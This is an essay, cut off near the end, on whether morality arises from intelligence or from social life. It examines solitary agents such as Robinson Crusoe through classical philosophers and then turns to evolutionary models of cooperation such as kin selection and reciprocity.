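# Whether morality comes with intelligence or only with life in groups

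## What would count as a moral system, and what as a solitary agent?

One view is that morality comes with intelligence, so any agent that could reason well enough would arrive at moral standards, or at least be bound by them. The opposing view is that morality exists because beings live together, and that an agent without companions would neither have a morality nor need one. Philosophers have argued about this since antiquity, and biologists and psychologists later joined them with theories of how moral feeling evolved and studies of other animals. Much of the argument is about solitary agents, real or imagined, because they might have intelligence without company.

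The usual example is Robinson Crusoe, the shipwrecked sailor of Daniel Defoe's 1719 novel, who spends more than twenty years alone on an island before he meets the man he names Friday. We can ask whether Crusoe has a morality during those years, whether he needs one, and whether morality binds him whatever he thinks about it. Defoe's Crusoe seems to have one. He reads the Bible, reproaches himself for having defied his father, and, when he finds the remains of a cannibal feast, debates at length whether he would have any right to kill the men who held it. But he grew up in York and brought his English Protestantism with him, so his example is weak evidence of what his intelligence could have produced unaided.

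### Three questions about Crusoe

The puzzle about Crusoe combines three questions that need different kinds of answer. The first, about origins, is whether intelligence causes moral thought or whether moral thought also requires a life, or an ancestry, among others. This is a factual question, and evidence from animals and human evolution bears on it. The second, about concepts, is whether norms could count as moral if there were nobody else for them to concern. Observing Crusoe would not answer this, since two people could agree about everything he does and feels and still disagree about whether to call it morality. The third, about obligation, is whether morality binds every rational agent, including Crusoe, regardless of what the agent accepts or cares about.

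*What We Owe to Ourselves* (Kanygina, 2018), a dissertation on whether people have duties to themselves, separates two meanings of "morality is social". The first is a claim about history, that moral emotions and judgements evolved because they helped creatures living in groups to reproduce. The second is a claim about content, that morality is a device for handling conflicts between people and so does not extend to conduct that affects nobody else. Kanygina points out that the first does not establish the second, because the origin of a reaction leaves open whether the reaction is right. In the same way, counting may well have begun among people who kept track of herds and debts, but two and two still make four for someone alone on an island. Whether morality resembles arithmetic in this way is part of the dispute, and an evolutionary history would not settle it.

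### What the word "morality" refers to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts for his or her own behaviour. Anthropologists use this sense when they describe the morality of the people they study, and their descriptions imply nothing about how anyone else should live. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational agents would endorse under certain specified conditions. Such a code may not exist, and if it does, perhaps no society has ever put it forward. Barrett (2026) notes in *Morality* that cognitive scientists have typically studied morality in the descriptive sense. A philosopher who asks whether morality binds Crusoe, however, usually has the normative sense in mind.

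Crusoe has a morality in the descriptive sense as soon as he accepts a code for himself. The normative sense is harder to apply to him. Rational agents would presumably endorse many rules of prudence, which serve an agent's own good over its whole life, but few people would call all of those rules moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore observes that universal endorsement is not enough and that something further must distinguish the moral code. That further feature might be impartiality, or it might be the function of making it possible for people to live together in groups. Choosing the second excludes Crusoe's private conduct from morality by definition. The conditions of endorsement can also involve other people. The philosopher Bernard Gert imagined rational persons who seek agreement with all other rational persons and rely only on beliefs that all of them share, such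 as the belief that everyone is fallible and vulnerable. Crusoe can work out what such people would agree on, but he has to reason about other people to do it.

A moral code is the particular set of norms that an individual or group accepts, while moral capacity is the ability to judge conduct as right or wrong, whatever the standard. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat pork and someone who thinks it wrong to eat any animal have different codes but share the capacity. The capacity and the codes could have different sources. The biologist Francisco Ayala held that the capacity came with human intelligence and the codes with culture. A moral system includes more than a code. It is a set of norms, values and motives by which agents judge conduct right or wrong, together with whatever makes them heed it, such as conscience or the threat of punishment.

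### Definitions by function

Many scientists define moral systems by what they do for the creatures that have them, and the definitions tend to mention cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the biologist Richard Alexander, in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), equated morality with reciprocal altruism. This means helping others at some loss to oneself, and it benefits the helper because help tends to be returned. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives a broader definition in *The Righteous Mind*. He counts values, virtues, norms, institutions and evolved psychological mechanisms as a moral system when they work together to "suppress or regulate self-interest and make cooperative societies possible". Crusoe has nobody to exchange favours with and no society to make possible, so he appears to have no moral system under either definition.

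On Alexander's definition he probably does. Haidt's is less clear, because a rule can serve a group without being about how people treat each other. Haidt's list of the domains of moral judgement includes purity, alongside harm, fairness, loyalty and authority, and Barrett gives examples of moral disapproval where nobody seems to come to harm, such as eating a forbidden food or privately thinking ill of someone. A food taboo can help hold a group together even though it governs what a person eats when alone. So a castaway who keeps to his people's diet on an empty island is following a rule from a moral system in Haidt's sense, even though the rule does not concern his treatment of anyone.

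A standing objection to definitions of this type is that some moralities are dysfunctional and do not make cooperation possible. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, is that many human hearts fail to do what hearts are for but are still hearts. The reply also covers Crusoe, whose code came from a system with the right function and is merely idle on the island. It does not cover an agent that never had companions, because its rules never belonged to a cooperative system and so cannot be a broken or idle piece of one. Another worry is that the definitions are too broad, since law and convention also help people live together, and a theorist who wants to keep these apart from morality needs some other test.

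All of this fits loosely with the social conception of morality, the view that norms count as moral only if they govern how agents treat one another. On the wide conception, morality also covers how an agent should live when no one else is affected. Bloomfield (2008), in *Morality and Self-Interest*, traces the wide conception to the ancient Greeks and calls it "Socratic" because it starts from the question of how one ought to live. The social conception starts from how one ought to behave toward others, so on that view, he says, there is no morality for an agent alone on a desert island. On the Socratic view, the castaway may still face moral questions, since he can live well or badly there. Immanuel Kant is usually read as holding a wide conception, which includes duties such as developing one's talents. Act-consequentialists hold one too, though less obviously, because they judge each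 act by the goodness of its consequences, and that standard applies even to someone alone on an island.

### Baier, Frankena and Falk on the definition

Philosophers argued in the 1950s and 1960s over whether the definition of morality should refer to other people. Kurt Baier, whose book *The Moral Point of View* appeared in 1958, held that the moral standpoint is that of "we". Bloomfield's encyclopedia entry *Moral Point of View* (2019) reproduces Baier's list of the features that make a rule a moral rule. The rule must be part of a group's mores, be backed by characteristically moral pressure, be teachable to everyone, and be more than a taboo. There must also be principles for applying it and for making exceptions to it.

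Crusoe's private resolutions fail on the first item. Kanygina also places Baier among the philosophers who trace morality to a human predicament, in which people have limited sympathy for one another and want more than there is to go round. On Baier's account, Crusoes who each lived on their own island would have no use for a morality, because their interests would never collide. Baier kept to the general idea in later work, in which a moral order is "a social order of some sort", according to the National Humanities Center's page on *The Rational and the Moral Order*.

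In a 1966 paper, William Frankena distinguished formal from social definitions of morality. On a formal definition, people have a morality if they have a guide to action that prescribes what ought to be the case and that they treat as overriding everything else. Both Gandhi and Hitler had a morality in this sense. A social definition keeps these conditions and adds a substantive one, that the guide must take account of how a person's conduct affects others. Robinson Crusoe, before he meets Friday, can easily meet the formal conditions. He meets the social one only if his code still includes rules about other people, as it does in Defoe's novel.

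The formal definition also has critics. *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?* discusses Geoffrey Warnock's view that a principle can be moral without having overriding authority. Someone might sincerely recognise that something is morally right and still think other considerations more important. If Warnock is correct, we could not learn what Crusoe's morality is by finding out what he treats as his supreme rule of life.

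W. D. Falk's essay "Morality, Self, and Others" (1963, reprinted in Bloomfield) opens with a dialogue between two speakers called In and Out. In received what looks like a decent moral upbringing, with lessons about sharing sweets, keeping one's word, working, saving and giving up drink. The reasons given were mostly about In's own good. In was told, for example, that drink leaves one a wreck and that one cannot provide for the future without savings. Out says that this was no moral education at all. Out holds that moral duties are those people have for the sake of others, and that a castaway whose island was "devoid of man or beast" could not conceivably have any.

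In eventually lets Out reserve the word "moral" for what people ought to do on account of others, but does not accept that reasons to do with oneself are therefore any less binding. Falk compares this to the case of a lay analyst, a psychoanalyst who has no medical degree. The rules for using the word "doctor" exclude lay analysts, but they don't determine whether a lay analyst can cure anybody. The point applies to Baier's list as well as to Out's position, though Falk was not answering Baier by name. The contemporary he does name is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

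### What a definition cannot settle

Falk seems to be right about this, which rules out one quick way to win the argument. If norms count as moral only when they govern how agents treat one another, then an agent with no one to treat well or badly has no morality by definition. We wouldn't need to study Crusoe to establish this, and we would learn nothing about him from it. The same goes for stronger versions, such as the analysis in *Too Much Morality* (Finlay 2007), on which morality is "essentially and radically other-regarding".

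A definition can just as easily settle the question in favour of intelligence, though critics of arguing by definition mention this less often. Bloomfield grants that, on the wide conception, even rabid selfishness is a form of morality, however mistaken. If we combine that conception with a formal definition, any agent intelligent enough to form a settled view of how to live has a morality. The claim that morality comes with intelligence is then nearly true by definition, and so not very informative.

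People can still have good reasons for preferring one definition. Catherine Wilson, for instance, takes morality to be essentially about relations between "Person 1 and Person 2", though she allows in a parenthesis that one can perhaps behave immorally toward animals or oneself. She wants to get clear about relations between persons first, which is harmless as a starting point because it doesn't permanently exclude the solitary case. Kanygina argues that no definition can exclude that case before substantive moral inquiry, since the inquiry is meant to find out, among other things, whether any moral requirements concern only oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that the claim that morality governs only behaviour that affects others is controversial, and so probably does not belong in the definition even if the correct moral theory turns out to entail it. Scientists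 have not found a boundary that philosophers could borrow either. In July 2026, Barrett described the problem of identifying the limits of the moral as unresolved.

Several questions remain if we set aside the word "moral". Would an intelligent agent living alone come to judge its own conduct, and feel something like guilt when it fell short? Would it have reasons that hold whatever it wants, as moral reasons supposedly do? If it ruined its health through laziness, would that be a mistake or a wrong, and if a wrong, to whom? (A duty can concern oneself but be owed to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives the example of someone who promises a friend to stop wearing tacky hats.) Would any rules be useful to the agent? A defender of the social conception could answer yes to nearly all of these questions and still refuse to use the word "moral",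 but the two sides would then have very little left to disagree about.

### Kinds of solitude

"Alone" is nearly as hard to define as "moral". Robinson Crusoe is an isolated agent, one who grew up among others and is now by himself. He has a language, a religion and a conscience that he acquired in company, and he hopes to be rescued. Some social definitions would therefore count him as having a morality. *The Nature of Morality* proposes that someone has a morality if and only if the attitudes of others matter to that person as such, and Crusoe can meet this condition by remembering his father and caring what he would have thought.

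A never-social agent has never had companions, so nobody has taught it anything and it has nobody's opinion to remember. A sole sentient being lives in a world where nothing else can feel or want anything. Crusoe is not a sole sentient being, because he has a dog, cats, a parrot and a herd of goats, and he can be cruel to any of them. Under a theory that forbids cruelty to animals, he therefore has duties before Friday arrives.

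| Agent | Grew up among others? | Can it help or harm another being now? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agent | Yes | Possibly: animals, or people who arrive later |
| Never-social agent | No | Possibly: animals that were never companions |
| Sole sentient being | Either | No |

The categories overlap. The last survivor of a dead world would be both an isolated agent and the sole sentient being, while a never-social agent might live in a sea full of fish. The never-social agent is the most useful case for studying the origins of morality, because Crusoe's morality might come from his upbringing. Even a never-social human would be an imperfect test, because their ancestors lived in groups. If natural selection in those groups built moral feeling into the human brain, the feeling might appear in someone who had never met anybody. A creature whose ancestors were also solitary would be a better test.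 For questions about obligation, upbringing matters less than whether there is anyone to wrong, so the hard case is the sole sentient being.

None of these agents is in the position of Gyges, though they are easily confused with him. In Plato's *Republic*, Gyges is a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and he uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. The story challenges morality by suggesting that people behave justly only out of fear of punishment, and that many would see no reason to do so if they could be sure of escaping it. Gyges can act without witnesses, but he still has other people to harm, which a sole sentient being does not. His story is therefore about whether an agent has any motive to treat others well when nobody can catch it, not about what an agent could owe if there were no others. Crusoe lacks both witnesses and human victims, so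 his good behaviour on the island is weak evidence on either question.

Intelligence, the remaining term, should here mean the ability to form accurate beliefs, foresee consequences and choose effective means to one's ends. People sometimes use the word more broadly, and say that a brilliant swindler is not "really" intelligent because he lacks wisdom. That usage would repeat the error of the social definition in favor of the other side, since it would make morality part of intelligence by definition. The narrower meaning still allows that intelligence could lead to morality, because an agent that is good at forming accurate beliefs may well discover moral truths, if there are any that reasoning can reach, but this has to be shown by argument.

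Both sides also need to say how strong a connection they are claiming. "Morality comes from living in groups" can mean that group life is necessary for moral capacity, so that nothing could have it without living in a group, or that group life is sufficient, so that anything living in a group would have it. People who say it rarely specify which. A single agent that had never been social but judged its own conduct right or wrong would refute the claim that group life is necessary. Ants count only against the claim that it is sufficient, because they live in huge colonies but, so far as anyone knows, don't judge anything right or wrong.

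The claim that intelligence is sufficient for moral capacity conflicts with the claim that group life is necessary for it if an intelligent agent could exist without ever having been social. Such an agent would have moral capacity according to the first claim and lack it according to the second. If a mind needs company to become intelligent, no such agent is possible, and both claims could be true.

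## Why have philosophers thought that a being alone has no morality?

Thomas Hobbes and Aristotle held that justice is a relation between people, so a person alone cannot have it. David Hume held that justice exists because it is useful to people who live together. Adam Smith and Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that a person develops a conscience only among other people. Because the arguments about justice are about what a solitary being could owe and the argument about conscience is about what it could think, either kind of argument could be wrong even if the other is right.

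### Justice as a relation

Hobbes, in *Excerpts from Leviathan*, a selection from his book of 1651, describes a condition in which people have no government and each is at war with all the rest. Nothing is unjust in that condition, he says, and he supports this with a remark about a man who is entirely alone. It amounts to a short argument:

1. Any faculty of body or mind, such as the senses and the passions, could exist in a man who was alone in the world.
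2. Justice could not exist in such a man.
3. So justice is not a faculty of body or mind. It is a quality that people have in society.

The argument is valid, but one of its premises is that the solitary man lacks justice, and Hobbes expects readers to grant it. A reader might hold that Crusoe is a just man, since he has a settled disposition to give other people their due if any turn up. That reader will reject premise 2, and the remark gives him no reason to accept it.

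Hobbes gives a better reason in the next chapter. He thinks everyone by nature has a right to everything. People take on obligations by giving up part of that right, and they act unjustly when they go back on what they gave up. A man alone cannot be unjust in this way, because he has nobody to make an agreement with. Even renouncing a right without transferring it to anyone in particular requires other people, since for Hobbes it only means standing out of their way.

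Hobbes holds that people in the state of war cannot be unjust because they have no common power above them to make law, not because they are alone. Pomona College's *Hobbes on Justice* (2006), a teaching handout, points out that this is hard to reconcile with his claim that some agreements bind people even without a government. He may think that there are no moral obligations at all, only power, that the state's power creates obligations, or that obligations exist before the state but are rarely safe to honour without it. Which reading is right matters a great deal for politics but hardly at all for the solitary man, because on every reading he has no one to make an agreement with.

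In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the gods do not exercise moral virtues. Everyone supposes, he says, that the gods are supremely happy and active. They would look absurd making contracts and returning deposits. They face no dangers, so they have no occasion for courage. They have nobody to give money to, and it would be strange if they had money. Praising them for temperance would be tasteless, because they have no bad appetites to control. The only activity left is contemplation. Aristotle seems to assume that a being exercises a moral virtue only where its circumstances call for that virtue.

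If Aristotle is right that the gods, the best minds there are, have no use for moral virtue, that is a problem for the view that morality comes with intelligence. But the gods are a poor model for a solitary agent, because there are many of them and they have no needs or weaknesses. Crusoe is alone and has both. He falls ill, gets frightened and could drink too much. Of the virtues on Aristotle's list, he has no use for justice and generosity until somebody else arrives, but he still needs courage and temperance. Aristotle's reasons for excluding the gods therefore don't exclude Crusoe, though Aristotle might not have agreed, since he also says that a man chooses to do virtuous acts in so far as he "lives with a number of people".

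In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues separately that a man cannot be unjust to himself. Injustice leaves one party with too much and another with too little, so a man who wronged himself would have to gain and lose the same thing at once. Nobody can burgle his own house or steal his own property. A man who harms himself also does so willingly, but nobody is willingly treated unjustly. Aristotle allows only a metaphorical justice between the parts of one person's soul, like the justice between master and servant.

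Aristotle says that a man who stabs himself in anger acts unjustly, but toward the state. Without a state, the act would wrong nobody. But Aristotle also says the act is contrary to "the right rule of life", and that description doesn't depend on there being a state, so if breaking that rule is a real fault, a castaway can commit it.

Hobbes leaves the solitary man with a rule as well. He defines a law of nature as a general rule, discovered by reason, that forbids a man to destroy his own life or take away the means of preserving it. His laws about seeking peace and keeping agreements apply this rule to people who have neighbours. Someone without neighbours could still discover the rule and break it. So I think the argument that justice is a relation succeeds for justice and for anything else owed to another party. It doesn't show that a solitary being is free of rules, although a defender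 of the social conception will call the remaining rules prudence rather than morality.

### Justice as something useful

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume tries to show that usefulness to the public is the only source of justice by imagining people in different circumstances. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would have a reason to call anything "mine". If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, dividing property would be equally pointless. At the other extreme, after a shipwreck people may take whatever will save them, no matter who owns it. In each case justice stops being useful, and Hume expects us to agree that it also stops being binding.

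He then imagines that every human being could survive and reproduce without help, and that all contact between them was cut off. Such a being, he says, would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. The argument runs:

1. The obligation to be just comes entirely from the usefulness of just rules to society.
2. Rules of mutual restraint would have no use among self-sufficient beings who had no dealings with each other.
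3. So such beings would have no obligation to be just.

These beings resemble Baier's Crusoes on their separate islands, but Hume then adds company in stages. If the sexes unite and form families, each family adopts the rules it needs to survive but does not apply them to the rest of mankind. If several families join into one society, the rules extend to everyone in it but have no force outside it. If societies begin to deal with one another for mutual advantage, the rules extend further. Justice is thus absent for the solitary being and grows as it becomes useful to more people.

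The series supports premise 1 only if the obligation stops at each border. Suppose a ship's crew land on an inhabited island that they will never visit again, and are strong enough to take whatever they like. The crew and the islanders have never benefited from a shared rule, so on Hume's account robbing the islanders would apparently breach no rule of justice. Most people now would call it plainly unjust. Hume could reply that we react this way because we live among widely connected societies and apply our habits beyond the cases that produced them. That might explain the reaction, but it wouldn't show that the reaction is mistaken.

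Hume himself raises a harder case, a species living among us that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He says we would be bound "by the laws of humanity" to treat these creatures gently, but not by justice. They could have no rights or property against us, and would have to hand over anything we wanted. Hume thinks animals are plainly in this position. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine that American Indians were in it too, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests that the Europeans were wrong. But on his theory, their mistake about justice seems to have been about relative strength, so conquest would apparently have violated nobody's rights if the victims had been weak enough.

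Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, reports that the philosophers Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum doubt for this kind of reason that Hume can explain what is wrong with oppression. Cruise thinks a follower of Hume can explain it. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, observes that the weak creatures can obey, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. Hume seems to assume that because they are not parties to our conventions, the conventions will not cover them. It is hard to see why, since plenty of conventions protect infants, who don't take part in making them either.

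The case may refute Hume's argument or only limit it to justice. Suppose first that the critics are right and we owe the weak creatures justice. Then premise 1 is false, because something about the creatures themselves, perhaps that they can reason and resent, gives them a claim on us whether or not respecting it is useful. That would restore some obligations to Hume's self-sufficient beings. They are not strictly alone, since he says that each would press its own advantage against every other being as far as its power allowed, which it could hardly do if they never met. But it would restore no obligations to a sole sentient being, because justice would still be a relation and that being would have nobody to be related to.

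Suppose instead that Hume is right, and we owe the creatures humanity but not justice. Then we have an obligation to beings who can neither repay us nor retaliate, so not every moral requirement depends on being useful to the parties. A self-sufficient being could therefore have a duty of humanity toward an injured animal that crossed its path. Hume's description rules this out only by supposing that each of these beings loves itself alone, which makes them selfish as well as solitary. Their selfishness is what excludes the duty. For all the thought experiment shows, someone who grew up alone could be tender-hearted.

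Hume intends this as a limiting case, and it works as one. It also weakens his claim about where justice comes from, but that doesn't show that an agent that really is alone has any morality.

Another objection is that the argument proves very little, because Hume's "justice" covers hardly anything except property. On this reading, he shows only that solitary beings have no use for property law, which nobody doubted. Cruise replies that Hume's theory also covers promises, obedience to law and, when properly developed, restraint from threats and violence. This broader scope makes the conclusion more interesting, though everything on the list still involves someone else.

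### Conscience as something learned

In *The Impartial Spectator*, an abridged extract from his *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith considers a person who grows up without any contact with other people. Such a person, Smith says, could no more think about the merit of his own feelings and conduct than about the beauty of his own face, because he has no mirror for either. Other people provide the mirror for conduct, because their looks and behaviour show whether they approve.

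Smith describes how this works. We begin by judging other people, and soon notice that they judge us. We come to care what they think, so we try to imagine how our behaviour would strike a spectator. To do that, each of us divides into two persons, as it were, one who judges and one who is judged. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. To judge your own conduct, you have to look at it as a spectator would.
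2. People learn to do this only by finding that others approve and disapprove of them.
3. A person who grows up in solitude never finds this.
4. So such a person cannot judge his own conduct.

According to a commentary by Essential Scholars (2022), the islander in Smith's example might like one taste and dislike another, but would never think "I should not have done that".

The argument applies only to an agent that has never lived in society, which excludes Crusoe, who grew up among people. Smith says in the 1759 text that society is where a person "first" sees the propriety and impropriety of his own passions. Someone who has learned to judge himself as a spectator would can presumably keep doing so alone, as Crusoe does when he reproaches himself for disobeying his father.

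Premise 2 is the doubtful one. Suppose Smith's islander eats his whole store of food in autumn, goes hungry in winter, and in January thinks he was a fool. Smith insists that the judge must differ in some respect from the person judged, and the islander does differ from his earlier self, because he is now hungry and better informed, whereas in autumn he was full and careless. His memory seems to serve as a kind of mirror. Smith could answer that the islander only regrets a bad result, much as he might dislike a bitter berry, and has no idea yet of deserving contempt. The question is then whether anyone could get unaided from "that left me hungry" to "that was unworthy of me". Smith says not, but he offers no observations to support this, and his mirror analogy is not much help, since a man with no mirror can still see his reflection in a pool.

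Even if the argument is sound, some of what the islander does could still be right or wrong. Smith's comparison suggests that some of it is, because a man who has never seen a mirror still has a face, which other people could find handsome or ugly if they saw it.

Rousseau's solitary figure is less clever than Smith's. His *Discourse on Inequality* (1755, in the translation reproduced by UCF Pressbooks) describes humans before society as wandering through forests without speech or homes and meeting only by chance. They have no moral relations or fixed obligations to one another, so they can be neither virtuous nor vicious in the ordinary sense. Rousseau says we could call a quality a virtue if it helped the savage stay alive, but then the most virtuous savage would be the one who resisted his natural impulses least.

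The savage does have pity, an innate reluctance to see a fellow creature suffer. Rousseau thinks pity comes before reflection and that animals show it too, as when a horse avoids trampling a living body. It stops a strong savage from taking food from a child or a feeble old man, if he sees a chance of finding his own elsewhere. Pity therefore partly takes the place of laws and morals. But the savage has no conception of duty. When someone hurts him, he sees the injury as damage to be repaired, not as a crime that deserves punishment.

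Rousseau explains how conscience arises in *Lettre à Christophe de Beaumont* (1763), his reply to an archbishop who had condemned his book *Émile*. He describes conscience as a love of order that has become active. In his account, people can love order only once they know it, and to know it they must make comparisons and see how they stand in relation to others. In someone who has done neither, conscience is "nulle" (null). It becomes active when people start to look at their fellows and form ideas of justice. As Treguier (2017) explains, Rousseau wants to hold that conscience develops late in human beings but has an innate and unchanging principle. On his view, society activates this principle rather than creating conscience out of nothing.

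But Rousseau's savage is poor evidence that morality depends on company, because he lacks language, foresight and general ideas as well as companions. Rousseau calls him dull and stupid. We can't tell whether he has no conscience because he is alone or because he can hardly think. A better test would be a solitary savage who was also highly intelligent. Rousseau briefly supposes one, a philosopher of the woods who works out maxims of justice by abstract reasoning. He objects that the species would gain nothing, because the philosopher could not pass on his discoveries. That is a reason to doubt that morality could spread among solitary beings, but it leaves open whether one of them could have it.

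Rousseau didn't think that intelligence improved people morally. He says that reason turns the mind back on itself and weakens pity, so that a philosopher who hears a murder under his window can cover his ears and argue himself out of helping, while market-women go out and separate people who are fighting. This is satire more than evidence, but it illustrates how a person can use good reasoning to avoid doing what pity prompts.

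### The merits that Hume leaves

Besides justice, Hume's *Enquiry* covers qualities that we admire because they are useful to the person who has them (section 6). They include industry, frugality, patience, perseverance, forethought and "strength of mind", by which he means the ability to stick to a distant aim when an immediate pleasure gets in the way. He says nobody will ever deny that such qualities are excellences. He counts them as part of personal merit alongside benevolence and justice, and thinks that anyone who accepts them cannot consistently hesitate to accept the others.

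If usefulness is the test, many of the virtues Hume lists would still be virtues on an island. A castaway needs industry and forethought at least as much as a London merchant does, and laziness will probably hurt him more. Secrecy, address and facility of expression are useless without company, and Hume describes discretion partly as a matter of dealing safely with other people. But the argument that a solitary being has no justice still leaves it with a good number of virtues, in Hume's broad sense of the word.

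This is hard to reconcile with one detail of his own thought experiment. He says that in the self-sufficient beings no reflection on future consequences would check the "headlong course of the passions". But a creature that depends entirely on its own activity for safety and happiness has strong reason to think about next winter. He can say that it would not restrain itself for the sake of others, though section 6 gives it good reason to do so for its own sake.

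Hume does not say that a solitary being has duties to itself. He mentions in passing a duty that a man "owes to himself as well as to society", but he is discussing honesty, which benefits the honest man because other people trust him. A man alone on an island would not get that benefit.

Hume also argues that we cannot approve of another man's prudence out of self-love, because he gets the benefit and we don't. We approve because we sympathise with him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* compares virtue and vice, on this theory, to colours, which would not appear if there were no observers. The observer need not be present. We can admire Brutus, who died long ago, by taking up what Hume calls the general point of view, from which we set aside our own interests and our distance from the person. We also set aside bad luck that prevents a good quality from doing any good.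 Hume says in his earlier *Treatise* that "Virtue in rags is still virtue", and adds that our love for it follows a man into a dungeon or a desert. So a generous person who is shipwrecked keeps the merit of generosity even with nobody to be generous to, and readers at home can admire Crusoe's industry.

A sole sentient being has no such audience and would have to be its own spectator. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thinks people adopt the general point of view because they could not otherwise discuss one another's characters and agree. A being with nobody to talk to lacks that motive. It could still value its patience for its usefulness, as it values a sharp axe. But Hume denied that reason alone can move anyone to act, so he could not rely on the being's intelligence to turn this into moral approval.

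## How does living in groups give rise to moral norms?

Hume thought that people adopt rules of justice because the rules are useful, and Smith thought that people learn to judge themselves by living among others who judge them. Neither explained why creatures with the necessary feelings exist. This needs explaining because an animal that helps others to its own disadvantage should leave fewer descendants than a neighbour that accepts the help and gives none. Since the 1960s biologists have found several ways in which natural selection can still favour help or restraint. Each depends on what happens to another creature, or on what that creature does in return.

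A strategy "pays" here if it leads to more offspring, and an animal can follow one without knowing it. Some behavior also looks like a sacrifice but isn't one. *The Evolution of Morality* (Allchin 2009) describes meerkats that stand guard and call loudly when they see a predator, which looks dangerous. But fieldworkers found that the sentinels choose places close to a burrow, mostly stand guard after they have eaten, and hide sooner than most of the others. The puzzle concerns help that does leave the helper worse off.

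### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton pointed out that a gene for helping relatives can spread, because relatives are likely to carry copies of it. Hamilton's rule states when natural selection favours such help:

rB > C

C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. The relatedness r is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of a given gene from a recent common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

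Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to help its brother, and the brother raises three more chicks than he would have without help. Then rB is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick lost, so a gene that prompts such help will tend to spread. Counting copies of the gene gives the same result. The lost chick had a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene, and each of the three extra nephews and nieces has a one-in-four chance, so on average the help removes half a copy and adds three quarters of one. If the recipient were a half-brother, rB would be only 0.75, and selection would work against the same act.

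Belding's ground squirrels seem to fit the rule. Unlike the meerkats, squirrels that raise the alarm get eaten more often than those that don't. Females settle near their birthplace and so live among relatives, while males move away. Allchin reports that females spend more time on guard than males, and that they call more when close relatives are nearby.

Animals can care for their offspring without an idea of family duty. Boobies on the Galápagos Islands recognise their young only by location. They stop caring for a chick that falls outside the ring of guano around the nest, even if it is right next to them. Natural selection favoured this behaviour because location usually picks out the birds' own offspring.

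Costly help can never satisfy Hamilton's rule for an agent with no relatives within reach, because none of the benefit can go to kin. Such an agent might still have inherited a tendency to care for others from ancestors who lived among relatives. Few animals fall entirely outside the rule, since mothers often care for their young even in solitary species.

### Partners who meet again

Unrelated animals help each other too. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that such help can pay if the recipient later returns it. Game theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With the standard payoffs, a player receives:

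| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, which earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that after each round there is a probability w that the same two players meet again. Suppose also that each follows a policy of permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. A player who keeps cooperating with such a partner can expect

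R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A player who defects now gets T once, and then P in every later round:

T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives R ≥ T − w(T − P), and so

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cooperation can last if the players have at least an even chance of meeting again. If that chance is 0.9, a cooperator expects 30 points in total and a defector 14. If it is 0.2, the cooperator expects 3.75 and the defector 5.25. Delaying defection doesn't change which strategy earns more, because the player faces the same choice in every round.

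The threshold depends on how the players retaliate. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Because a player who defects can restore cooperation by cooperating again, tit-for-tat needs a higher chance of meeting again, two thirds with these payoffs. Below that, a player can gain by alternating between defection and cooperation. Permanent retaliation prevents this, but a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

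The condition also doesn't explain how cooperation gets started. In a population where everyone always defects, a lone cooperator gets 0 in its first round while the others get 1, and it never makes up the loss. Trivers's theory needs another source of initial cooperation, and kinship is a plausible one.

Vampire bats are the usual example from nature. A bat starves within a few days if it finds no blood, and 7 to 30 per cent of bats find none on a given night. According to Allchin, when a hungry bat nuzzles a roostmate's throat, the roostmate regurgitates some blood about five times in eight. Bats often return to the same roost, so a donor that later goes hungry may be roosting with the bat it fed.

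An agent with no partners never enters a game like this. That is not the same as having w = 0, which describes a traveller who meets each stranger once and would do best to cheat them. If there is no second player, nobody can share with the agent or cheat it, and "cooperate" and "defect" don't describe anything it could do. (Some theorists treat a person's present and future selves as partners who bargain with each other, which would be an exception.)

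### Reputation and the choice of partners

Reciprocity between two people does not explain why anyone would help a person they will never see again. Such help may still benefit the helper if somebody else is watching. Richard Alexander called exchanges in which the return comes from a third party "indirect reciprocity", and he described moral systems as systems of such exchanges. For example, Ann helps Ben, Carl hears of it, and Carl is then more willing to help Ann.

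The biologist Martin Nowak gives a simple condition for reputation to sustain cooperation. Suppose that each time one person helps another, the giver loses c and the receiver gains b. Cooperators help everyone except known defectors, and people know a given person's record with probability q. A cooperator among other cooperators gains b − c per exchange. A defector loses nothing but receives help only from those who don't know its record, so it gains (1 − q)b. Cooperators do better if q > c/b. If the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 4, people need to know each other's records more than a quarter of the time.

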